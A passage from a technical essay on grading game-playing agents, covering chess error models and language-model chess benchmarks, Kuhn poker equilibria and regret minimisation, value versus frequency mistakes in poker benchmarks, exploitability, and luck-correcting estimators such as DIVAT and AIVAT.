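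The losses $\delta_i$ are not plain centipawns. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth) found that, in a large set of tournament games, the average error was almost twice as large for a player half a pawn ahead as for one in a level position, and more than twice as large for a player half a pawn behind. It is more likely that people judge differences between moves relative to how lopsided the position already is than that masters play half as well as soon as they get an advantage.

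The model therefore divides each small loss by $1+|x|$, where $x$ is the current advantage in pawns. Dropping from level to one pawn down then counts as $\ln 2 = 0.69$, and dropping from two pawns up to one pawn up counts as $\ln(3/2) = 0.41$. Near equality, this correction is much stronger than Lichess's. It makes the second loss 41% smaller than the first, while Lichess's Win% formula makes it only about 6% smaller. Regan and Haworth were modelling which moves people choose, while Lichess was estimating who wins.

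If a level position has only two legal moves and one is a pawn worse than the other, then with the published parameters a 2700-rated player would choose the worse move about 10% of the time, and a 1600-rated player about 21%. If the 2700-rated player had a two-pawn lead, their figure would rise to about 17%.

The games from 2006 to 2009 give a sense of how engine measures vary with human skill:

| Rating of both players | Chose engine's first move | Average scaled error (pawns) |
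| --- | --- | --- |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

A 1600-rated player has practically no chance against a 2700-rated one, but their rates of agreement with the engine differ by only 13 percentage points. Their average errors differ by a factor of about 2.4. Regan and Haworth found nearly the same parameters at each rating level in games from the late 1970s as in more recent games, which is evidence against the popular belief that ratings have inflated.

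Regan and colleagues turned the fitted parameters into a performance rating on the Elo scale. The method gave a rating of 2744 for 45,870 moves from twenty elite tournaments, with a 95% interval of 2722 to 2766. The players' official ratings averaged 2760. It gave 2154 for the 219 moves that one 2544-rated player made at the 2011 Canadian Open, with an interval of 1610 to 2698. Grading decisions removes much of the noise in results, but a single tournament is still too short to measure one player's skill precisely.

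### Who chose the positions?

A casino deals all blackjack players hands from the same distribution, so their average regrets are directly comparable. In chess, the players create the positions they have to solve. By Anderson's formula, a top player who always faced a blunder potential of 0.9 would blunder on 8% of moves, and an amateur who always faced 0.5 would blunder on 6%. The amateur would look better on any measure that averaged errors without regard to difficulty. ChessBase's *The quality of play at the Candidates* gives the same caveat about computer scores for the 2013 tournament that selected a title challenger, and Regan and colleagues write that even their scaled error does not by itself indicate skill.

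A player may also seek complicated positions as a strategy. They will make more errors but may still win more games, because the opponent has to solve the same complications. The player's average loss includes these extra errors but not the errors the opponent makes.

To account for differences in difficulty, an evaluator can give every agent the same positions, which is practical for programs but not for champions who have died. When the positions differ, the evaluator can compare each error with what a model of choice, such as Regan and Haworth's, predicts for that position. Guid and Bratko wrote in their later article that the problem of difficulty was still not completely resolved.

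### Language models at the board

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models in full games of chess. The models played Black. On each turn they could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move, but they weren't shown the earlier moves. Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models trained to reason before answering won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. A few of the best models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average player on Chess.com.

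Kolasani and colleagues graded moves by running Stockfish 17 to a depth of 20 plies and converting its scores to Win% with the Lichess formula. A move that lost at least 30 points of Win% was a blunder, at least 20 a mistake, and at least 10 an inaccuracy. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found Stockfish's best move on 4.1%. The reasoning model o4-mini, on its medium setting, blundered on 4.2% and found the best move on 19.5%. That 19.5% is not comparable with the 43% for people rated 1600, because the engine, depth and opponents all differed. Against a random mover, a competent player is soon so far ahead that many moves win easily, and finding the engine's top choice hardly matters.

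The cutoffs may be looser than intended. Losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers Win% by 25 points, which counts as a mistake under these cutoffs, although Lichess describes it as a major blunder. A mix-up of scales could explain this, because the bracketed part of the formula runs from −1 to 1, and a fall of 0.3 on that scale is only 15 points of Win%.

Moves close to any cutoff are hard to label reliably. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell good moves from bad, and it left such moves out because of this difficulty. Of the 265 moves it kept, 224 were sound, so a model that called every move sound would have been right 84.5% of the time.

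### Forced mates and illegal moves

A forced checkmate has no natural value in centipawns, so evaluators have to choose one. LLM CHESS uses +1000 for any mate the player can force and −1000 for any mate the opponent can force. A player who misses a forced mate but keeps a score of +500 therefore loses 500 centipawns, which adds 12.5 to the average loss over 40 moves. If mate were worth 10,000, the same mistake would add almost 240 and outweigh everything else in the game. The choice makes little difference in Win%, which the mistake lowers by 11 points if mate is worth 1000 and by 14 if it is worth 10,000.

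Under the +1000 rule, a player also loses nothing by delaying a mate, as long as the mate is still there. Kolasani and colleagues describe no cap on ordinary scores, so a player who goes from +1400 to a forced mate would appear to lose 400 centipawns. According to Business Standard's *Chess (#1038)*, Guid and Bratko's system caps evaluations at three pawns so that one gross error can't dominate a player's average.

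Illegal moves are a bigger problem because engines can't score them. In LLM CHESS, a model that attempts an illegal move gets an error message and can try again, but it loses the game after three failed attempts in one conversation turn. Failures to follow instructions, including illegal moves, ended 71.9% of games for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games through such failures and none by checkmate.

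Stockfish grades only the moves that reach the board, so none of these failures enter the blunder rate. Suppose a model loses an average of 3 points of Win% on 40 moves and then forfeits from a level position. Its average stays at 3, but counting the forfeit as a loss of the remaining 50 points would raise it to about 4.1. Neither convention is obviously right, because a forfeit may reflect poor chess or just trouble with the interface. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, leaving the model nothing to do but move, o4-mini on its low setting rose from 73.3% to 96.7% against the random player.

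Newer models play much better. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 on one chess leaderboard in April and at 1511 on the LLM CHESS leaderboard, well ahead of the previous leader there, GPT-5 on its medium setting, at 1087. A small hobby site, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 2178 on its high setting. The model's ratings differ by as much as 667 points because they depend heavily on the opponents, the prompt and the reasoning setting. The same site rates Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2243 on its medium setting, with 99.8% of its moves legal. That rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% interval of 2038 to 2449, so it isn't yet clear that the newer model is stronger.

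### Finding a good move and winning the game

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested whether models that find a strong move can also follow it up. Its benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. The positions come from classical treatises, so models may have already seen some of them. An engine search supports nearly all the mates, but it isn't the full proof that a tablebase provides. Twelve models each played every position three times against a strong engine.

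When the models could see the updated board and the legal moves, they opened with the engine's preferred move in 26.1% of attempts, compared with 3.3% expected from choosing at random. Of the attempts that began with the preferred move, 13.9% ended in a win, compared with 0.8% of those that began with another move. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, opening with the preferred move in 45.1% of attempts and winning 22.1%. It won at least one of its three attempts on 46 positions, but all three on only 7.

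Scoring rules affect these figures too. The engine couldn't load two of the positions, so a simpler program defended them. Those two positions produced 39 of the 178 wins, and without them the overall win rate falls from 4.2% to 3.3%. In a harder setting, where models had to track the board from the list of moves, the share of attempts forfeited for invalid or missing actions rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. But these forfeits partly reflect that setting's misleading prompt, which described the standard opening position instead of the endgame. Of the illegal first moves, 70.5% would have been legal in the standard opening.

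The evidence from Chai and colleagues supports grading more than the first move, but not their broader conclusion that evaluators should score complete games rather than single moves. A typical mate in the benchmark takes nine plies, or five moves by the attacker, and one mistake can forfeit the win. If its errors were independent, a model that found the first move 45% of the time and each of the next four 84% of the time would win about 22% of its games, as Gemini did. In most positions the defender also threatens mate, so a slow move can turn a win directly into a loss.

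Grading every move would count all those slips and show where they happened. The benchmark's records contain the position before and after each move, so an evaluator could still run an engine on those positions and find each move that turned a winning position into a drawn or lost one.

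## What does a poker solver's grade capture, and what does it miss?

A poker solver grades each action by how much it earns against an opponent who plays an equilibrium policy. The grade means the same thing as in blackjack when the opponent plays that policy, but it can mislead when the opponent plays differently. Some serious poker mistakes also have zero regret.

### Three cards and two players

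Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* completely solves a very small version of poker. Each of two players puts in one chip, the ante, and draws one card from a deck containing only a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either checks, which means betting nothing, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player can call by matching the chip or fold and lose the ante. After a check, the second player can either check too or bet one chip, and if they bet, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other, or two if there was a bet.

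Some choices are easy. A player should never call with the jack, which always loses, or fold the king, which always wins. The difficult choices are whether to bluff with the jack and whether to call with the queen.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed opponent. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average result. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for all other policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

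$$u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*) \;\le\; u_1(\pi_1^*,\pi_2).$$

The middle term is the value of the game, $v$, and every equilibrium of such a game has the same one. The right-hand inequality is why poker players study equilibria: an equilibrium policy earns at least $v$ on average, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far any other policy falls short of that guarantee:

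$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

The second player's definition is the same with the roles reversed. Kuhn found that $v$ is −1/18, so the first player loses an eighteenth of an ante per hand on average. He attributed the disadvantage to having to act first.

### Why the policy has to be random

Blackjack and chess always have a best policy that never randomises, but Kuhn poker has no equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose the first player bets every king and never bets a jack. A second player with a queen then folds to every bet, so the king wins only the ante. If the first player also bets every jack, the second player should call with a queen, because calling breaks even on average while folding loses one chip. But then each bluff loses two chips, so the first player should stop bluffing.

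The first player should bluff with a jack just often enough that a second player holding the queen earns the same by calling as by folding. Let $q$ be the chance that a bet comes from a jack when the second player holds the queen. Calling earns $2q-2(1-q)$ and folding earns −1, and these are equal when $q=\tfrac14$. The first player should therefore bet a jack one third as often as a king. Let $c$ be the chance that the second player calls a bet with the queen. Bluffing with a jack earns an average of $1-3c$ against a queen and −2 against a king, or $(-1-3c)/2$ overall. Giving up the jack loses 1, so bluffing and giving up are equal when $c=\tfrac13$.

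*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains that this indifference holds in every equilibrium. If one action in a player's mix were worth more than another, the player would do better by choosing it more often. So all the actions in the mix have the same value, and no action outside it has a higher one. A grader using regret therefore can't distinguish a player who calls with the queen a third of the time from one who always calls or one who never does.

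### How a solver finds the frequencies

Real poker is too large for this kind of algebra. Many solvers instead use counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays against itself many times and shifts each policy towards the actions it should have chosen more often. "Regret" has a slightly different meaning here. It is how much more an action would have earned than the program's current policy, given the opponent's current policy, and it can be negative.

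*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates the updating rule with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. A player who chose rock and lost to paper would have done one dollar better with paper and two dollars better with scissors. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are therefore 0, 1 and 2, and the player next picks them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then picks scissors and loses to rock. The new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the next probabilities to 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

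For poker, the program keeps such totals for every situation, meaning everything a player can see when about to act. Kuhn poker has 12 of them. Each pass goes as follows:

1. Calculate what each action would earn if both players then continued with their current policies, and subtract what the current policy earns in that situation.
2. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent would bring the game to that situation, as if the player had been trying to get there. Leaving out the player's own probability (this is the "counterfactual" part) lets the program keep learning about situations that its current policy avoids.
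3. Add the result to the running total for that action.
4. Set the next policy in proportion to the positive totals, or choose at random if there are none.

In symbols, with $w_t(s)$ for the weight in the second step and $R^{+}$ for a total with negative values replaced by zero,

$$R_T(s,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(s)\,\bigl[u_t(s,a)-u_t(s)\bigr], \qquad \pi_{T+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{R_T^{+}(s,a)}{\sum_{b}R_T^{+}(s,b)}.$$

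Take the first player's jack in Kuhn poker. On the first pass everyone acts at random. Betting the jack earns −0.5, because the opponent folds half the time, and checking earns −1.25, because this player still sometimes calls with a jack. The average is −0.875, so betting has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375. On the second pass the first player therefore bluffs with every jack. But the second player has learned something from the first pass too, and now always calls with the queen. Every bluff loses two chips, while checking and folding would lose one. Checking gains a regret of 1, which brings the totals to 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking. On the third pass the first player bluffs 37.5% of the time. (The weight is the same on both passes, so it cancels.)

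The policies keep swinging back and forth like this, but their average over all passes approaches an equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about the method. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by abandoning the averaged policies. The guaranteed bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, so making it ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many passes. The program Zinkevich's group wrote made two billion passes in under 14 days on four processors, for a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion states.

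### Mistakes that cost nothing against an equilibrium

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) divides poker mistakes into two types. A value mistake (an "EV mistake" in the paper) is an action that is never part of the equilibrium strategy and loses value against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock makes a large frequency mistake but no value mistake, because every throw breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random.

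Kuhn poker has both types. Here is what each opening choice earns the first player, on average, against two opponents. The first opponent follows Kuhn's equilibrium policy for the second player. It always bets or calls with the king, calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a check. Otherwise it checks or folds. The second opponent plays the same way, except that it always folds the queen to a bet.

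| First player's card | Choice | Against the equilibrium | Against the queen-folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | Check | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | Bet | −1 | −1/2 |
| Queen | Check | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen | Bet | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| King | Check | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| King | Bet | 7/6 | 1 |

The best choices average −1/18, the value of the game, in the third column and +1/9 in the fourth. To average +1/9, the first player bets every jack, which wins whenever the opponent holds the queen. The first player also checks every king, because a bet can no longer win a second chip from an opponent with the queen, and a check gives an opponent with the jack a chance to bluff.

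The queen-folder's exploitability is the difference, 1/6 of an ante per hand. Yet a solver gives those folds zero regret, because folding and calling with the queen both lose exactly one chip on average against an equilibrium opponent who sometimes bets. A first player who always bets the queen, however, makes a value mistake with a regret of 1/6. The queen comes up in a third of hands, so this player loses 1/18 per hand against the equilibrium, a third of what the queen-folder can lose to an opponent who exploits the folds.

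Fixing the opponent's policy leaves one decision-maker, as in blackjack, so the lemma that regrets add up still holds. The total regret is exactly how much the agent gives up against that opponent. For the same reason, matches against a fixed near-equilibrium program, such as those in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, test only for value mistakes, as Provost and colleagues acknowledge.

An evaluator could measure frequency mistakes by the distance between the agent's probabilities and the solver's, but that doesn't show how much an opponent can gain from them either. A second player who always calls with the queen is 67 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency and has an exploitability of 1/9. One who always folds the queen is only 33 points away but has a higher exploitability, 1/6.

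### Language models against the solver's answers

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 11,000 decisions from six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards and shares five public ones, and may bet as much as they have. The first three public cards (the flop) appear together, followed by the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river), with a round of betting before the flop and after each stage. Of the decisions, 1,000 come from before the flop and 10,000 from after it.

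Zhuang and colleagues took the correct answers from solvers and kept only decisions in which the solver's policy chooses one action more than half the time. They also balanced the answers among folding, checking, calling, and betting or raising, because a model that always folded would otherwise score close to 90%. Action accuracy measures how often the model chose the right kind of action, and exact match also requires the right amount for a bet or raise.

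GPT-4 scored 65.5% for action accuracy and 53.6% for exact match when given five worked examples. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 80.6% and 78.3% after training on 110,000 similar decisions.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju later gave the same 11,000 decisions to seven newer models, without worked examples. GPT-5-mini had the highest action accuracy, 59.9%, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49.1%, though a 2,000-token limit may have lowered its score. The prompts differed, so we can't safely conclude that these models play worse than GPT-4 did. Qwen2.5-7B scored lowest overall but highest on decisions where calling was correct, because it called indiscriminately.

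Sattiraju also notes that PokerBench doesn't publish the value of each action. Its scores therefore ignore the size of an error, just as scores based on agreement with a blackjack strategy table do. Provost and colleagues also consider PokerBench's set of decisions too narrow because people chose them manually.

Marking only the most frequent action as correct has a further problem. In Kuhn poker, the second player's equilibrium strategy folds the queen to a bet two thirds of the time and checks the jack two thirds of the time, so this rule makes "fold" and "check" the right answers. An agent that always gave them would score 100%, but it would never bluff and never call with a queen, and an opponent playing the best response would win 1/6 of an ante per hand from it. An agent that played the equilibrium would be marked wrong on those two decisions a third of the time.

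Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models with higher scores win more. They paired off three versions of their Llama model from different points in its training, with action accuracies of 61%, 70% and 81%, and had each pair play 50,000 hands. The higher-scoring version won every match, by 25 to 51 big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the minimum bet, and professionals consider winning 5 per hundred hands a good result. So the benchmark can distinguish between players that learned from the same data and differ greatly in skill.

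But the best of the three lost to GPT-4, which had scored 15 points lower, by 22 big blinds per hundred hands. They played only 1,000 hands, so luck could account for much of that margin, but Zhuang and colleagues found a plausible cause in the records. GPT-4 often made "donk" bets, which are bets into the player who led the betting in the previous round. Solvers rarely make them, so the Llama model had hardly seen any in training, and it lost every hand in which GPT-4 made one. Knowing the solver's answers gave it little help in these positions, which only a weaker player would create.

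Wang and colleagues had eight configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, state a probability for each action in two-player situations after the flop. The models' most likely action matched the solver's in 57.2% of cases, and their probabilities differed from the solver's by an average of 21 percentage points per action. In one example, the model holds a ten and a nine on a flop of eight, six and five, and faces a raise. Prompted directly, it mostly folds, while the solver's policy never folds and mixes calls with raises. If folding is worth less there than calling or raising, as the solver's policy suggests, the model has made a value mistake, whereas calling every time would have been only a frequency mistake.

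### More than one right answer

Comparing probabilities assumes that there is one correct set of them. The second player in Kuhn poker has only one equilibrium policy, but the first player has infinitely many. If $\gamma$ is the chance of betting with a king, Kuhn showed that the first player can choose any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, as long as the other two frequencies follow:

$$\Pr(\text{bet jack})=\tfrac{\gamma}{3}, \qquad \Pr(\text{call with queen})=\tfrac{\gamma}{3}+\tfrac13.$$

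In Kuhn poker, the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. At one end, the player never opens with a bet and calls with the queen a third of the time. At the other, the player bets every king, bluffs with a third of jacks and calls with two thirds of queens. Both strategies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and neither is exploitable. If a solver produced the first strategy, an evaluator comparing frequencies would mark an agent playing the second as wrong every time it bet a king. Such mismatches could account for some of the 21-point gap that Wang and colleagues measured, though nobody knows how much.

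Regret doesn't have this problem, since every action in any of these policies has zero regret against the second player's equilibrium. But combinations of actions that belong to no equilibrium also get a perfect grade. Suppose the first player bets every king and calls with two thirds of queens, but never bluffs. Each choice appears in some equilibrium and has zero regret. Yet an observant opponent would fold every queen to a bet, and the first player would lose 1/9 per hand, twice the unavoidable amount. An evaluator can't detect this from a single decision without knowing what the agent would have done with the other cards.

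Kingston and colleagues have the same problem in their five small games, because five of their eight measures compare the models with a single equilibrium when there may be many.

### Situations that an equilibrium never reaches

When $\gamma$ is 0, the first player never opens with a bet. Suppose a real agent, playing second against this policy, holds the queen and faces a bet anyway. The value of calling depends on how likely the bettor is to hold a jack. Because the policy never bets with either a jack or a king, calculating that likelihood means dividing zero by zero, so the value of calling is undefined.

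A common remedy is to assume that players occasionally slip. Kingston and colleagues add a "tremble" to the solver's policy, a small and equal chance of taking each action, so that every situation can occur. In the Kuhn example, this makes a jack and a king equally likely after the unexpected bet. Calling then breaks even and folding loses a chip, so always folding the queen, which previously had zero regret, now has a regret of 1. The grade depends on how players are assumed to slip, since the regret would return to zero if they slipped three times as often with a king as with a jack.

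Kingston and colleagues say that their tremble gives a fixed standard but does not compute a "perfect equilibrium", which would also require each player's policy to be a best response when everyone might slip. This matters most for weak agents, because their mistakes more often take them into situations that equilibrium play rarely reaches. GPT-4's donk bets raise the same problem in a larger game, although solvers do make a few.

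### Beating a weak opponent

An equilibrium policy protects the agent from loss but isn't designed to maximize its winnings. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker calls every bet, even with a jack, but otherwise follows the equilibrium. A first player with the queen should bet against this opponent. Betting breaks even on average, because it wins two chips from the jack and loses two to the king, while checking still loses a third of a chip. The solver would give this bet a regret of 1/6 of a chip, even though it earns 1/3 of a chip more than checking against this opponent.

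In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to look for such opportunities in the record of earlier hands against the same opponent and adjust its play. They tested it in Kuhn poker and in Leduc hold'em, a small game with two rounds of betting, against opponents programmed to have typical human faults, such as betting too much. In Leduc it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the opponents it had trained against, compared with 0.5 for a similar agent that trained only against versions of itself. In Kuhn poker the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. A grade based on equilibrium play could easily rank the agent that won more below the other.

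Defenders of equilibrium play reply that an agent who exploits others becomes exploitable. Against an opponent who folds queens, a first player who bets every jack and checks every king gains 1/6 of an ante per hand over equilibrium play. If the opponent switches to a best response, which includes calling every bet with the queen, the first player loses 7/18 per hand instead of the 1/18 lost at equilibrium, even when calling with the best possible share of queens. The extra loss of 1/3 is twice the earlier gain. An opponent who folded queens for 100 hands and then played the best response for 900 would give up about 17 antes and win back 300 from a first player who failed to adjust.

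Murgoci and colleagues report that their agent lost nothing against equilibrium opponents, but this doesn't answer the objection. In this example, the first player's exploitative policy also loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, and only an opponent who looks for the weakness would reveal it.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a compromise in their 2015 paper on safe opponent exploitation. A policy is safe if it guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. They showed that an agent can depart from the equilibrium and remain safe if it risks only what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. The agent must count those gains at their expected value, because it would lose the guarantee if it risked winnings that came from luck. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) adapts one of their methods and reuses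 their test opponents. One of these opponents plays at random for 100 hands and then plays a best response for the remaining 900, to punish agents that keep exploiting for too long.

The difference between value and frequency mistakes therefore matters to the players as well as to the grader. Calling a bet with a jack is a gift because it loses one chip more than folding, even against an equilibrium player who often bets. The agent can then risk the chips it gains from this mistake to exploit its opponent. An equilibrium player gains nothing when its opponent always folds the queen, so an agent that wants to punish that mistake has to put its guarantee at risk from the first hand.

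A grader who knows the opponent's policy can compute the best response to it and use that as the reference policy, while one who knows nothing about the opponent has good reason to use the equilibrium. In most real matches, the grader knows something about the opponent but not its full policy, and the grade then depends on how much the agent could reasonably have inferred from earlier hands.

### Three or more players

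With three players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees anyone a minimum result. In one simple game, three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three choose at random, they break even on average and nobody can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. All three choosing heads every time is also an equilibrium. If one player chooses at random while the other two always choose heads, each is following an equilibrium policy, but the random player pays two dollars half the time and so loses a dollar per round on average. A solver that had found the random equilibrium would still give that player a perfect grade.

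Poker has the same difficulty. Three-player Kuhn poker adds only one card and one player to the two-player game, but *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that even this game is hard to solve by hand. It has a known infinite family of equilibria and may have others. Within the known family, the second player can shift winnings between the other two players without reducing their own. The first and third players' results therefore depend on a choice they can't influence, and the second player has no reason to choose either way.

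*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) says that an equilibrium strategy has no theoretical benefits with three players. The agent it describes still plays one, chosen because it has the best worst case if the other players also stay within the known family of equilibria. Equilibrium strategies can work well in practice, but the theoretical argument for using them as the grading standard doesn't hold with more than two players. PokerBench's pre-flop decisions come from a six-player game, so departing from the solver there does not necessarily make a model exploitable in the two-player sense.

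### What measuring exploitability would require

In two-player games, exploitability would catch the frequency mistakes that regret misses and give every equilibrium the same score. But it measures a complete policy, so the evaluator needs the agent's probability for every action in every situation, including those that never came up in play, and must then compute the best response to that policy. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) explains that this conventionally means going through the entire game tree, and it presents a faster method for large games.

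Researchers have calculated how much poker programs lose to a perfect opponent in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. Cepheus, introduced in 2015, loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. *Game Theory*, by Nebel and Mattmüller, puts the number of situations at $10^{14}$ in two-player limit hold'em and at $10^{161}$ in the no-limit game with deep stacks, too many for any computer to go through.

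Language models also take more work to grade, because an evaluator usually has to estimate their action probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, whereas Cepheus's are stored in a table. About 100 answers per situation give a standard error of at most five percentage points. Kuhn poker would then require 1,200 answers, which is easy, but limit hold'em would require $10^{16}$.

Sampling errors also bias the exploitability estimate upward, because a best response exploits them as if they were real weaknesses. Suppose a second player in Kuhn poker calls with the queen a third of the time on average, but in only 28 of 100 samples. The estimated exploitability would be 0.027 antes per hand, although the policy's true exploitability is zero. If the agent adapts to earlier hands, every possible history of play also becomes a separate situation to estimate.

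Exact exploitability can be computed for smaller parts of the game. Wang and colleagues did this for two situations on the river, the last round of betting, with two bet sizes allowed. They tested simple decision trees that they had trained to imitate a solver, and found exploitability between 0.13% and 0.35% of the pot. A decision tree can list its probabilities for every hand at once, while a language model would need to be asked repeatedly about each possible hand. The same test would still be feasible for a language model, but it would cover only those endgames.

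An evaluator can also train an opponent to beat the agent. In a two-player game, whatever that opponent wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, if they play enough hands to rule out luck. If the trained opponent doesn't win, either the agent has no large weakness or the opponent didn't find it.

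## How can luck be removed from a result without grading each decision?

Suppose a player wins 11 chips after getting a good card and loses 9 after a bad one, and each card is equally likely. The player earns 1 chip per game on average, with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator who thinks a good card is worth about 8 chips and a bad one about −8 can subtract those values from the results, which leaves 3 or −1. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 2. The number of games needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the evaluator now needs one twenty-fifth as many.

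Statisticians call the subtracted quantity a control variate, and it doesn't have to be accurate. Card values of 2 and −2 would leave results of 9 and −7, which also average 1, with a standard deviation of 8. Even values with the wrong sign, −8 and 8, would leave 19 and −17. These average 1 too, although their standard deviation is 18, so the evaluator would have done better to leave the results alone. The average survives because the card values themselves average zero. If they don't, the evaluator subtracts their average first. For a result $X$ and a card value $W$,

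$$X' = X - (W - \mathbb{E}[W]), \qquad \mathbb{E}[X'] = \mathbb{E}[X].$$

The evaluator needs to know only $\mathbb{E}[W]$ exactly, and can calculate it from the chosen card values and the probabilities of the cards. The more closely $W$ tracks the result, the fewer games the evaluator needs. With a correlation of 0.9 and the best scaling of $W$, 19% of the variance remains, so the evaluator needs about a fifth as many games.

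In blackjack, the control variate can be what a baseline policy would have won on the same hand. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) describes how Wolfe subtracted this amount from the player's winnings on each hand, then added the baseline's known average winnings. This reduced the standard deviation as much as 50-fold. A player who nearly always agrees with the baseline gets a difference of exactly zero on most hands, so little noise is left. The method works only with a single decision-maker, because an opponent, as in poker, might have reacted differently to the baseline's play.

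### Correcting for the cards

A poker hand contains several deals, and the evaluator corrects for each one. Let $h$ be everything that happened before a deal, $a$ the cards that might come and $p(a\mid h)$ their probability. Let $V$ be any estimate of the player's average result from a given point. If the player's final result is $u$ and the cards that actually came are $\hat a$, the luck-adjusted result is

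$$\hat u = u + \sum_{\text{deals}} \Bigl(\sum_a p(a\mid h)\,V(ha) - V(h\hat a)\Bigr).$$

Each bracket is the estimated value before the deal minus the estimated value after it, so helpful cards lower the adjusted result and harmful cards raise it. The bracket averages zero for any $V$ because the value before the deal is an average over the possible cards, weighted by their actual probabilities of being dealt.

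Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved this for every $V$. They also proved that every unbiased correction, meaning one that keeps the average right however the players behave, has this form for some $V$. Setting $V$ to the true values leaves the least noise.

Zinkevich and colleagues give the example of a hand of limit hold'em in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Two more sixes come on the flop, and Alice loses nine small bets. But on the last round she checks and calls where most players would bet, which saves her a big bet, worth two small ones. They conclude that she outplayed Bob and lost to an unlucky flop.

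Their value estimate came from DIVAT, a tool that Darse Billings and Morgan Kan built for two-player limit hold'em. DIVAT assumes that both players bet according to the strength of their cards, following rules that an expert wrote. In a 10,000-hand match between a strong human and a program, DIVAT lowered the standard deviation from 5.5 small bets per hand to 2.0. The human's lead became statistically significant after about 100 hands instead of 800.

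Writing such rules for each new game is hard, so White and Bowling learned $V$ from past hands instead. Their tool, MIVAT, combines simple features, such as the chance that a player's cards will win and the size of the pot. They trained it on 450,000 hands and tested it on another 50,000. In two-player limit hold'em, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39 without an expert's rules, nearly matching DIVAT's 2.24. In two-player no-limit hold'em, the reduction was only about 23%.

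### Correcting for the players' own randomness

Good poker players randomise, which adds luck that DIVAT and MIVAT don't remove. For example, the second player in Kuhn poker might call a bet a third of the time when holding the queen. Against a jack, calling wins two chips and folding loses one, so this policy averages zero, and the gain or loss in a single hand comes from the player's random choice. If the evaluator knows the policy, the same kind of correction subtracts two chips after a call and adds one after a fold, making the result zero either way.

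*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) added such corrections for every player whose policy the evaluator knows and combined them with an older technique that uses hidden cards. An opponent who can't see a player's cards would have acted the same way if the player had held different ones. So the evaluator can average the payoff over all the hands the player might have held, weighting each by how likely the player's policy was to make the observed bets with it.

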